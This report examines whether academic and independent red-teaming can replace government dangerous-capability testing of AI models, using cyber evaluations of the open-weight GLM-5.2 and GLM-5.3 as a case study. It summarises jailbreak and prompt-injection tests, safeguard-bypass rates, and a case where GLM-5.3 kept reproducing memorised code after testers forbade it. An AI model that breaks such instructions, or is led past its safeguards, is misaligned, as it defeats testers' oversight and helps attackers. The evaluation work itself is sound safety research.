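# Can distributed academic red-teaming replace centralized dangerous-capability testing?

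## Who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and how

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as writing a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into someone else's computer. In red-teaming, which overlaps with these evaluations, people try to make a model do harmful things so they can see what it is capable of and whether its protections work.

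Government institutes, AI companies and the companies' contractors generally do centralized testing, with privileged access to models or with secret material. Universities, nonprofits and independent researchers generally do distributed testing, without that access and mostly on models that anyone can download. Whether distributed testing could replace centralized testing depends on what the test involves and what it is for.

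### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluator starts with a risk model, an account of how something the model can do could lead to harm in the world. For example, a criminal with little technical skill might use the model to break into a water company's control systems. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how its staff do this. If the feared attacker is a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's, and the evaluator might take them from recorded sessions with real novices. The attack also requires several skills: scanning a network, finding a flaw, exploiting it and moving on to the next machine. AISI had found that a model's performance varies greatly from one area of cyber work to another, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the rest. Ideally, the evaluator also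 decides in advance which result would count as alarming.

Evaluators don't let models attack real targets such as water companies, so they use proxy tasks. A common form is "capture the flag", in which the evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves it. A cyber range is a larger proxy, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out an attack of many steps. For either kind of task, someone has to argue that success on the proxy is evidence of what the model could do in a real attack. This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, discusses construct validity at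 length. The guide mainly covers ready-made tests with automatic grading. Tests of AI agents, including capture the flag, fall outside its formal scope, though the Network expects many of the same practices to apply.

The evaluator next tries to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A language model on its own only produces text, so to attack anything it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the output and try again. The evaluator also chooses the prompts, how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets, and may give it extra training for the task.

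If evaluators tune prompts on the same tasks whose results they report, the score comes out too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for a final run, with nobody looking at those tasks beforehand. This is sensible, but it leaves few tasks for the final run. A set of 100 leaves about 25. If the model solves half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 0.1, so the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Repeating each task reduces the noise in the model's answers but not the error from having so few tasks. The Network notes that a very large set needs a smaller share for tuning, but someone would have to write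 those tasks first.

A captured flag is easy to score. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use a second AI model as the grader, with a marking scheme from human experts, and check a sample of its marks against human ones. Evaluators must also choose whether to report success per attempt or over several attempts. A model that captures a flag in 10% of independent attempts will capture it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The 65% figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep retrying, unless the first failure trips an alarm, in which case the 10% figure is.

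Someone then has to read the logs, because an average score doesn't show what may have distorted it. The model may have cheated by finding a solution file that an engineer carelessly left on the machine or by looking up the answer online, which raises the score. It may have refused the task, or the company hosting it may have been running a compressed, weaker copy, either of which lowers the score. The model may also have behaved differently because something in the prompt indicated that this was a test.

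A score of 48% also means little without a baseline, which can be human experts, novices or older models. The most direct comparison is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with a model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. These studies are slow, and AISI considers them impractical for every domain. The method is also still taking shape. The US standards agency issued a draft guide in November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" is the federal government's new term for AI.)

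Because the better methods are slow, the AI Security Institute (AISI) planned in 2024 to test in tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results trigger manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, which take another week or two. Only the most serious findings lead to full expert red-teaming and possibly an uplift study, which take several weeks. AISI acknowledged that nobody knows how well the automated tests predict the results of the slower ones. This is a weakness because the slower tests aren't run if the automated tests miss a dangerous capability.

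The last step is to work out what a score of 48% means for the water company. The Network's guide omits this step. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft, has a part on analysing and reporting results, but turning a score into a statement about risk still requires the risk model from the first step. AISI itself warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

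### Capability and safeguards

A model that fails a capture-the-flag challenge may lack the skill or may have refused to try, and an evaluator who confuses the two will misjudge the risk. A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards, so AISI wants a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, and the option to switch off the developer's other protections. A safeguard test uses the protected version that users will get and measures how much work it takes to get harmful help from it.

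Developers protect models with model-level safeguards, which are refusals trained into the model, and system-level safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and account controls they run around it. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The developer cannot impose filters on other people's copies, and users can train the refusals away. The AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that even keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which seems a sturdier safeguard, did not necessarily hold up when open-weight protein models were trained further. A closed model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is available only through its developer's service, so both kinds of safeguard stay in place.

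A university lab testing an open-weight model has the same weights an attacker would have, so it can remove the refusals and measure capability directly. With a closed model, the lab can test only the product. When a request is refused, the lab often cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter, let alone what the model would have written otherwise.

### The testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its first public survey of frontier AI trends drew on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

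Its American counterpart was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when, according to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 that tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms still in use in December. The center's model assessments up to the summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI.

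CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and works with the defense and intelligence agencies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mandate that also includes resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and securing US dominance of international standards. Readers of a CAISI assessment of a Chinese model therefore have good reason to want a second opinion, though these goals don't by themselves make the results wrong.

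AI companies have their own red teams, which get the earliest and deepest access to a model but work for the firm that wants to sell it. Companies also bring in outside specialists, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats; Irregular, a security firm that tests offensive cyber skills; and METR, a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own. Other nonprofits are further from the companies, such as SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management, and FAR.AI, a Californian research group that looks for ways to break models and their safeguards. University groups both run tests and work on testing methods. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for instance, uses its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents to advise the government on its draft guide.

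Specialist organisations that test models by agreement with a developer don't fit neatly into either centralised or distributed testing. They are separate from the developer and have their own expertise and reputations, but the developer controls what they see and for how long, and may have a say in what they publish. Their role can also change between projects. They might test a closed model by agreement one month and a downloaded model on their own the next.

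The phrase "third-party testing" obscures differences among outside testers. AISI uses it for testing by anyone other than the developer, including governments. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) classify contractors separately as "second-party" and value third parties for having no commercial or contractual ties to developers. When a company announces that outsiders have tested its model, Bommasani and colleagues want to know how much time and access the outsiders had, whether the company paid them, and what they were free to disclose.

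### Coverage, rigour and reproducibility

Three standards are useful for comparing the camps. Coverage is the share of relevant threats, models and attack routes that the tests reach. Rigour is how well a test supports the conclusion people draw from it, which requires enough runs, strong elicitation and a valid measure. Reproducibility is whether another group can repeat the test and get the same result. Versions of rigour and reproducibility already appear in European rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

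It is hard to do well on all three at once. A private benchmark, whose test set is unpublished, is more rigorous because developers can't train on the answers, but other groups can't repeat the test. Automated tests are broad but give low-confidence results. Expert red-teaming goes deeper, but AISI reported that it usually tried each scenario only once, which gives others little evidence to check.

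Repeating a test exactly is difficult even when everything is published. Two hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different abilities, and answers vary even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Open weights help because the files stay the same, while a closed service can change at any time, but the tester still has to run the model properly.

### Can one replace the other?

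One argument for distributed testing, made by Bommasani and colleagues, is that thousands of people are willing to look for risks in AI models, far more than any company employs or contracts for the purpose. They add that outsiders have no commercial ties, and that their variety makes them more likely to notice problems a developer's staff would miss. They see legal threats from developers as a serious obstacle and support a safe harbor for good-faith researchers. Their argument about numbers seems strongest for problems that ordinary ingenuity can find, since more volunteers add little to a test that needs a virologist.

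The case for centralized testing depends on access to secret information. The AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that state-backed testers can build national-security knowledge into their evaluations, and that detailed risk models often need highly sensitive information about how harm could occur and who might cause it. This is plausible but hard to check, because the best evidence for it would itself be secret. AISI is also a state-backed tester, so it has an interest in the claim.

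Both sides accept that others have a role, though. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that states could use the federal institutes' expertise for standardized evaluations. AISI wrote that the science gets richer as more groups attempt it, and it gives away Inspect, the software it uses for its own tests.

"Replace" can mean taking over any of three jobs, and they make very different demands.

One is finding problems, where a single success is enough and the developer can check it by repeating it. Having many testers helps a lot. If each tester has a 1% chance of finding a given flaw, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 testers working independently will find it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Real testers copy each other's tricks, so the true figure would be lower, but adding testers would still improve the odds.

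Measuring the upper limit of a model's capabilities is much harder, because a failed attempt is evidence of a limit only if the attempt was strong. Three hundred weak attempts that all fail do not show that a strong one would fail too. The tester needs the best available elicitation methods and a version of the model that does not refuse. Even AISI, which had privileged access, said in 2024 that it was a long way from being able to claim it had come close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

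The remaining job is to inform the release decision, which requires results to reach someone who can act on them in time. AISI tests some models before release, and according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, its findings help companies make deployment decisions. In 2024, AISI did not think the science was good enough to certify a system as safe. A university group that downloads an open-weight model on release day may do excellent work, but the developer has already released the model and cannot recall the files. The group's findings can still help businesses deciding whether to use the model, defenders preparing for its misuse, and the developer when the next version is ready.

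## One open model tested by several groups: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. Both are open-weight models, so government institutes, a rival AI company and independent firms could all examine the same files. Several of them tested how useful the models would be to a hacker. Their results are a natural experiment in whether outside testers reach the same answers as government ones, though an imperfect one, because the testers chose their own tasks, budgets and software, and any of these can change a score.

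### How far GLM-5.2 trailed closed models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring one kind of skill, such as cryptography, attacking a website or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) per attempt. AISI sorts the tasks by who could normally do them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten.

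GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. The evidence is thin at the expert level, where each task is worth 12.5 percentage points.

AISI also tested the model ten times on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections (subnets). The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Limited to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 on average reached step 7 using slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, and then stalled. Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older, got about as far. The range has no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended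 company would be harder to break into.

AISI concluded from these comparisons that open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The apparent narrowing rests on only two recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is from another Chinese company. On the range, DeepSeek's model must lag by more than seven months, outside AISI's estimate, because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. However, AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

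CAISI placed GLM-5.2 similarly using a different method. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the agency downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own cloud servers and used two public tests. In ExploitBench, a model has to build working exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and 39.3% on CTF-Archive, while Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and 48.4%.

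To turn scores like these into a date, CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam marking. Every model gets an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger would solve it 10 times in 11. After fitting abilities and difficulties to many models' results, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. This method can compare models that did not all take the same tests. But it gives each model only one ability number, which hides any difference between its performance on short and long tasks, and AISI found such a difference in GLM-5.2.

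The security firm Irregular found the same unevenness when it hosted GLM-5.2 itself and ran three suites of tests for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). The model did best on bounded technical tasks. It solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and nothing in open-ended research on real targets. In the multi-stage scenarios, it often scouted the network and got through an early stage but could not build on that progress. Irregular placed it in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable and noted that all three did better on the multi-stage scenarios.

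AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. Irregular, an outside tester, thinks the problem was sustaining the plan, since the model's individual techniques were about as sophisticated as those of the closed models. This is useful for forecasting because, if sustained planning is the bottleneck, an open model could become much more dangerous through general improvements in agents, without learning any new hacking techniques.

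SaferAI had less access than any of these groups, reportedly using only Z.ai's public API. According to the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, GLM-5.2 solved 29 of 34 tasks from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag problems, and SaferAI estimated the lag at two to four months. These figures deserve less weight than the others because they are second-hand.

| Tester | Access to GLM-5.2 | Tasks | Runs | Budget | Finding |
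|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open weights, not through Z.ai's own service | 70 narrow tasks; "The Last Ones" | 5 attempts per task; 10 runs of the range | 2.5 million tokens per attempt; 100 million per range run | 4 months behind on narrow tasks, nearly 7 on the range |
| CAISI | Weights on its own cloud servers | ExploitBench (41 tasks); CTF-Archive (285) | Not stated | 300 messages per ExploitBench task; 1 million weighted tokens per CTF-Archive task | Level with Opus 4.6, so 4 months behind |
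| Irregular | Self-hosted weights | Bounded tasks, multi-stage scenarios, open-ended research | Not stated | Not stated | Near Opus 4.6, but no solves on long attack chains |
| SaferAI (as reported) | Public API | 34 Cybench tasks | – | – | 29 solved; 2 to 4 months behind |

### What a lag in months leaves out

An open model can lag closed models by only a few months and still be much less capable. Anthropic announced its closed model Mythos Preview in April, and CAISI measured it at 57.2% on ExploitBench. That was more than two and a half times the score of GLM-5.2, which came out two months later and was supposedly four months behind. AISI warned that its lag estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

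Measuring how far an open model lags behind closed ones also requires access to the closed models. For its capability tests, CAISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. A tester with an ordinary account would count some refusals as failures, which would lower the closed models' scores and make the open model look closer to them than it is. Some testers could not have included Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders of important software.

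This may partly explain why SaferAI's reported lag is shorter than the others, but a simpler explanation is that Cybench leaves little room to separate strong models. A model that solves 29 of the 34 tasks scores 85%, and a stronger model can solve at most five more. Good and very good models therefore get similar scores, which makes the time between them look shorter. With 34 tasks, the 95% margin of error is also about 12 percentage points either way. SaferAI could have found too small a gap even if it ran its tests perfectly.

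The lag does not measure the price of an attack, which also matters because an attacker who can afford twice as many attempts has less need for the better model. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token range run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved every time, the average cost was $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

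### GLM-5.3 and the score that rose from 0.61 to 8.34

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits the whole improvement to further training. That training included practice at cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model.

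Z.ai's own results support the claim that GLM-5.3 edged past its Western rivals at finding security flaws, but not at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). On ExploitBench, where the model is given the flaw and has to build the attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, while eWeek reported 78.0% for Mythos 5.

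A developer has an interest in its own scores, but two government bodies, CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute, also ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on the work of the institute, which is part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, gives the scores out of 16 as about 8.70 from Z.ai, about 9.8 from CAISI and 8.34 from the Japanese institute. CAISI's score should be higher than the institute's because CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each task, while the institute made one attempt. Z.ai seems to have reported its score honestly.

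The Japanese institute's first result for GLM-5.3 was 0.61, far below GLM-5.2's 2.80 on the same test, while others were reporting that the new model was better at attacks. Staff found in the logs that in 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool, which models use to submit exploits. It may therefore have written working exploits without getting credit for them. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of the exchanges.

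The institute then changed three settings in its harness, the scaffold around the model. It sent the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message, kept the reasoning it received in the running context, and explicitly set reasoning mode to on. Calls to the grading tool rose from 19 to 181, and every task now got a grade. GLM-5.3's score rose from 0.61 to 8.34 with the same weights and the same test. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it does not know which mattered.

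A government institute made this mistake with a well-known public test and a model it could download. Its privileged status did not prevent the mistake, and reading the logs, which anyone can do, fixed it. CAISI had avoided the same mistake with GLM-5.2 by following Z.ai's recommended settings, including the one for preserving the model's reasoning. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores on science and mathematics questions before trusting its own set-up. That check is good at detecting a damaged or badly compressed copy of a model, but probably poor at detecting a harness fault that appears only over hundreds of messages.

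A less dramatic fault would be harder to catch. If GLM-5.3 had scored 5 instead of 0.61, it would have looked like a modest improvement, and nobody would have had much reason to open the logs. A smaller fault may have lowered GLM-5.2's score, which rose from 2.80 to 3.37 under the new settings, though the rise could also be luck because each task ran only once. The institute had already used the lower figure in a note on 2 October, which concluded that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. By then GLM-5.3 had been out for about a month.

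With the harness working, the Japanese institute found that GLM-5.3 reached the top level of attack on eight of the 41 tasks. On seven of these, it could run arbitrary code on the target. Opus 4.8 reached the top level once, and GLM-5.2 never did. The 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours of running time. The institute stressed that it had tested V8 on its own, without the sandbox and other protections of a real browser, so taking over V8 is not the same as taking over someone's computer. It also pointed out that attackers can vary the tools and prompts, so the tasks GLM-5.3 failed do not show the limit of what it can do.

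Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and judged that both could build complete exploits without human help. If that is right, an open model matched the April jump within four to five months, close to the lag AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own model, so it benefits when people see open release as dangerous. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the ExploitBench scores are consistent with that.

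In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that when Irregular ran its long attack scenarios again, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once, moving from machine to machine through simulated networks and repairing its own scripts. Irregular had not seen an open model do better. If these were the same scenarios that GLM-5.2 had failed, the two models differ on three, all completed by GLM-5.3. If two equally good models differed on three scenarios, the newer one would complete all three by chance one time in eight, so this result alone is only moderate evidence of progress.

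According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress on long scenarios in GPT-5.2, from December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. So AISI's June finding that open models are closer to the frontier on single exploits than on long attacks also held for GLM-5.3.

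| Tester | Published | Test of GLM-5.3 | Attempts | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 14 August | CyberGym; ExploitBench | – | 84.5%; 54.4% (8.70 of 16) |
| CAISI | 17 September | ExploitBench | Best of 3 per task | About 9.8 of 16, as cited by 日本時事新聞 |
| Fasano and colleagues (Anthropic) | 29 September | Simulated misuse | – | Simple techniques got past the safeguards 64–100% of the time |
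| Irregular | Late October | 13 multi-stage scenarios | – | 3 completed at least once, as told by Pogorelec |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | ExploitBench | 1 per task, up to 300 exchanges | 8.34 of 16, after a first result of 0.61 |

### Whether the models refused

SaferAI reportedly saw no refusals from GLM-5.2, whereas CAISI found that the model refused most of the malicious cyber requests it received. CAISI's report contains two tests with opposite results, which explains most of the apparent conflict.

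In one test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 single questions about offensive hacking, such as how to develop an exploit or evade a defence. CAISI made the malicious purpose of each question plain, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks (text meant to stop a model from refusing), and the model still refused most of the questions when CAISI used the most effective one. The jailbreaks tended to make the answers less detailed.

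In the other test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 messages each. Each task requires writing a working attack, but there is no stated intent to harm anyone, and security professionals do such work every day. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. The sample is small, so a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). But AISI also reported that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open models, and Irregular had no refusals from GLM-5.3 in its 13 scenarios.

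So GLM-5.2 mostly reacted to how a request was worded, and capture-the-flag tasks like SaferAI's are worded as exercises. A tester who reports "no refusals" on such tasks has learned that the model will do the work, but not whether it would refuse someone who admits to being a criminal. The exploit tasks are more informative for estimating risk, since a criminal can leave out that admission. CAISI regards its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts and did not remove the trained refusals.

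Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 better. Baptista and Chen reported that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service, so downloaded copies have only the trained refusals. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

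These results also show that what a tester can learn about safeguards depends on access. SaferAI used Z.ai's API, so it would have encountered any filters the company ran, as an ordinary customer would. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and tested the model as someone with a private copy would use it. A complete assessment of an open model's safeguards would need both kinds of testing.

### How much the agreement is worth

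The best evidence that outsiders can match government testers comes from tests of GLM-5.2. AISI, CAISI and Irregular used different tasks, and all placed the model close to Opus 4.6 on short technical work. AISI and Irregular also found that it did worse on long attacks. An error in one test set could not have produced this agreement.

Z.ai, CAISI and the Japanese institute got similar ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3, but they all used the same 41 flaws in the same piece of software. Their agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable, at least once the harness works. It is weaker evidence of how well the model hacks in general, because if the test is a poor guide to that, all three results would be wrong in the same direction.

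The V8 flaws were public before the tests, so GLM-5.3 may have read about the fixes, or even seen finished exploits, during training. Irregular looked for this problem in a separate test, in which the model had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Pogorelec, code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as support for what the model had already found. The model kept reproducing memorised code even when Irregular forbade it. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is already in the model's weights.

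How serious this is depends on the threat. Someone attacking a company that has not installed last year's updates gains as much from an exploit the model remembers as from one it invents, so a high ExploitBench score is concerning either way. But the score could greatly overstate the model's ability to discover unknown flaws.

Of the older models, the open GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's test and 21.0% in the Japanese institute's after the institute fixed its harness, a gap of 0.4 points. The gap was 5.5 points for the closed Opus 4.8, which scored 38.1% with CAISI and 32.6% with the Japanese institute. CAISI tested Opus 4.8 with its system-level safeguards switched off, which may account for some of the difference if the Japanese institute used the ordinary product. One pair of models proves little, but these results fit the idea that privileged access matters mainly for closed models.

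The 5.5-point gap also suggests that the published error margins may be too small. CAISI gives a standard error of 0.9 points for GLM-5.2 and 1.1 for Opus 4.8. Each of the 41 tasks has 16 flags, which mark steps toward full control of the target. The published errors match what you get by treating every flag in three runs of every task as an independent trial: for GLM-5.2, √(0.214 × 0.786 / 1,968) is about 0.009. If CAISI calculated them this way, they are too small, because the trials are not independent. A model that achieves full control will usually collect the easier flags too, and the three runs repeat the same task.

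The tests were fairly cheap to run. At AISI's estimated price, ten runs of "The Last Ones" with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460, and the Japanese institute's full ExploitBench run cost under $700. Hosting the model is harder. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters and takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, so it needs a server with several data-centre chips. Many universities have such servers or can rent them. But building a network like "The Last Ones" takes expert labour, and none of these groups seems to have had a testing record like AISI's, which goes back to 2023 and allowed AISI to say that the lag had shortened.

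Outside evaluators' results appeared sooner than CAISI's. Nine days after GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported on evaluations by two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep. CAISI's report is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release. Speed has some value when the leading open model changes every few weeks. In CAISI's ExploitBench results, Kimi K3, another Chinese model, overtook GLM-5.2 with a score of 32%. GLM-5.3 then scored far above both on the same benchmark.

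The outsiders were weak on documentation. AISI published its attempts, token limits and costs, and CAISI described its servers, its settings and the compressed version of the model it ran. Irregular published a verdict on GLM-5.2 without saying how many runs or tokens it used. Readers cannot tell whether "no solves" came after one attempt or fifty, which would be very different findings. Being independent did not cause this omission, and a page of methods would fix it.

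CAISI also tested whether someone could hijack GLM-5.2 by planting instructions in the emails, calendar entries or documents it reads while working for a user, which the outsiders' cyber assessments did not cover. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for better attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand these longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed ones. The test set is private, so other groups would have to build their own to check this.

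Universities contributed most visibly by writing the tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, and CTF-Archive draws on a training platform from Arizona State University. A government agency, a foreign institute and the model's own developer therefore all relied on academic work to measure GLM-5.3. No university ran any of the assessments compared here, although researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities joined Chinese security firms in Z.ai's red-teaming of GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews reported that together they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects.

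These academics worked with the developer, so their testing counts as centralized. All the outside assessments of GLM-5.3 in the table, including those by two governments, came out after the weights were due for release.

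## Who gets access to a model, how much, and when

Anyone with a large enough server could test GLM-5.2 for as long as they liked. The developer of a closed model decides who may test it before release, what they may do with it and for how long. These choices limit what a tester can find, and they also affect how strongly a failure to find anything suggests the model is safe. A week of failed attempts through an ordinary account is much weaker evidence of safety than two months of failed attempts with full access.

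### The model, the information and the time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) splits access into three parts, since a developer can give a lot of one but little of another.

Access to the model itself comes in three levels. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access also gives them some of the numbers behind each answer, such as the probability the model gave to each token, and lets them train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, they can also read and change the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They can see its gradients too, which show how a small change to each parameter would change the output.

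Testers may also need information that only the developer has about the training data, the product's set-up, the company's own test results and its safeguards. The developer can share each of these in more or less detail. For internal test results, the minimum is a bare assurance, such as OpenAI's to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, and the maximum is full reports and transcripts.

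Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun the ones that failed. When the Japanese institute had to rerun ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 because of its harness fault, the run took about 74 hours. A tester with one week of access to a closed model could complete two such runs back to back and have about 20 hours left to find the fault.

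Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into Access Levels 1 to 3 (AL1 to AL3). The table adds customers of closed models and people who have downloaded open ones, since most outsiders are in one of these two situations.

| Access | Model | Information | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a closed model | Prompts and answers, with safeguards on | Whatever the developer publishes | None |
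| AL1 | Black-box, plus a helpful-only version, copies from earlier in training, the raw reasoning and a way to switch filters off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assurances about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also further training, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also tool settings and the methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days |
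| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, training towards a goal the tester defines, and the filters themselves | Also detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |
| Download of an open model | Nearly everything in AL3, but not the filters on the developer's own service | Whatever the developer publishes | None |

AL1 is far better than an account anyone can buy, because it includes a helpful-only model, which ordinary customers don't get. The paper describes AL1 testers as short of time, yet it gives AL1 and AL2 the same minimum of 20 business days, so in practice the two levels differ only in model access and information.

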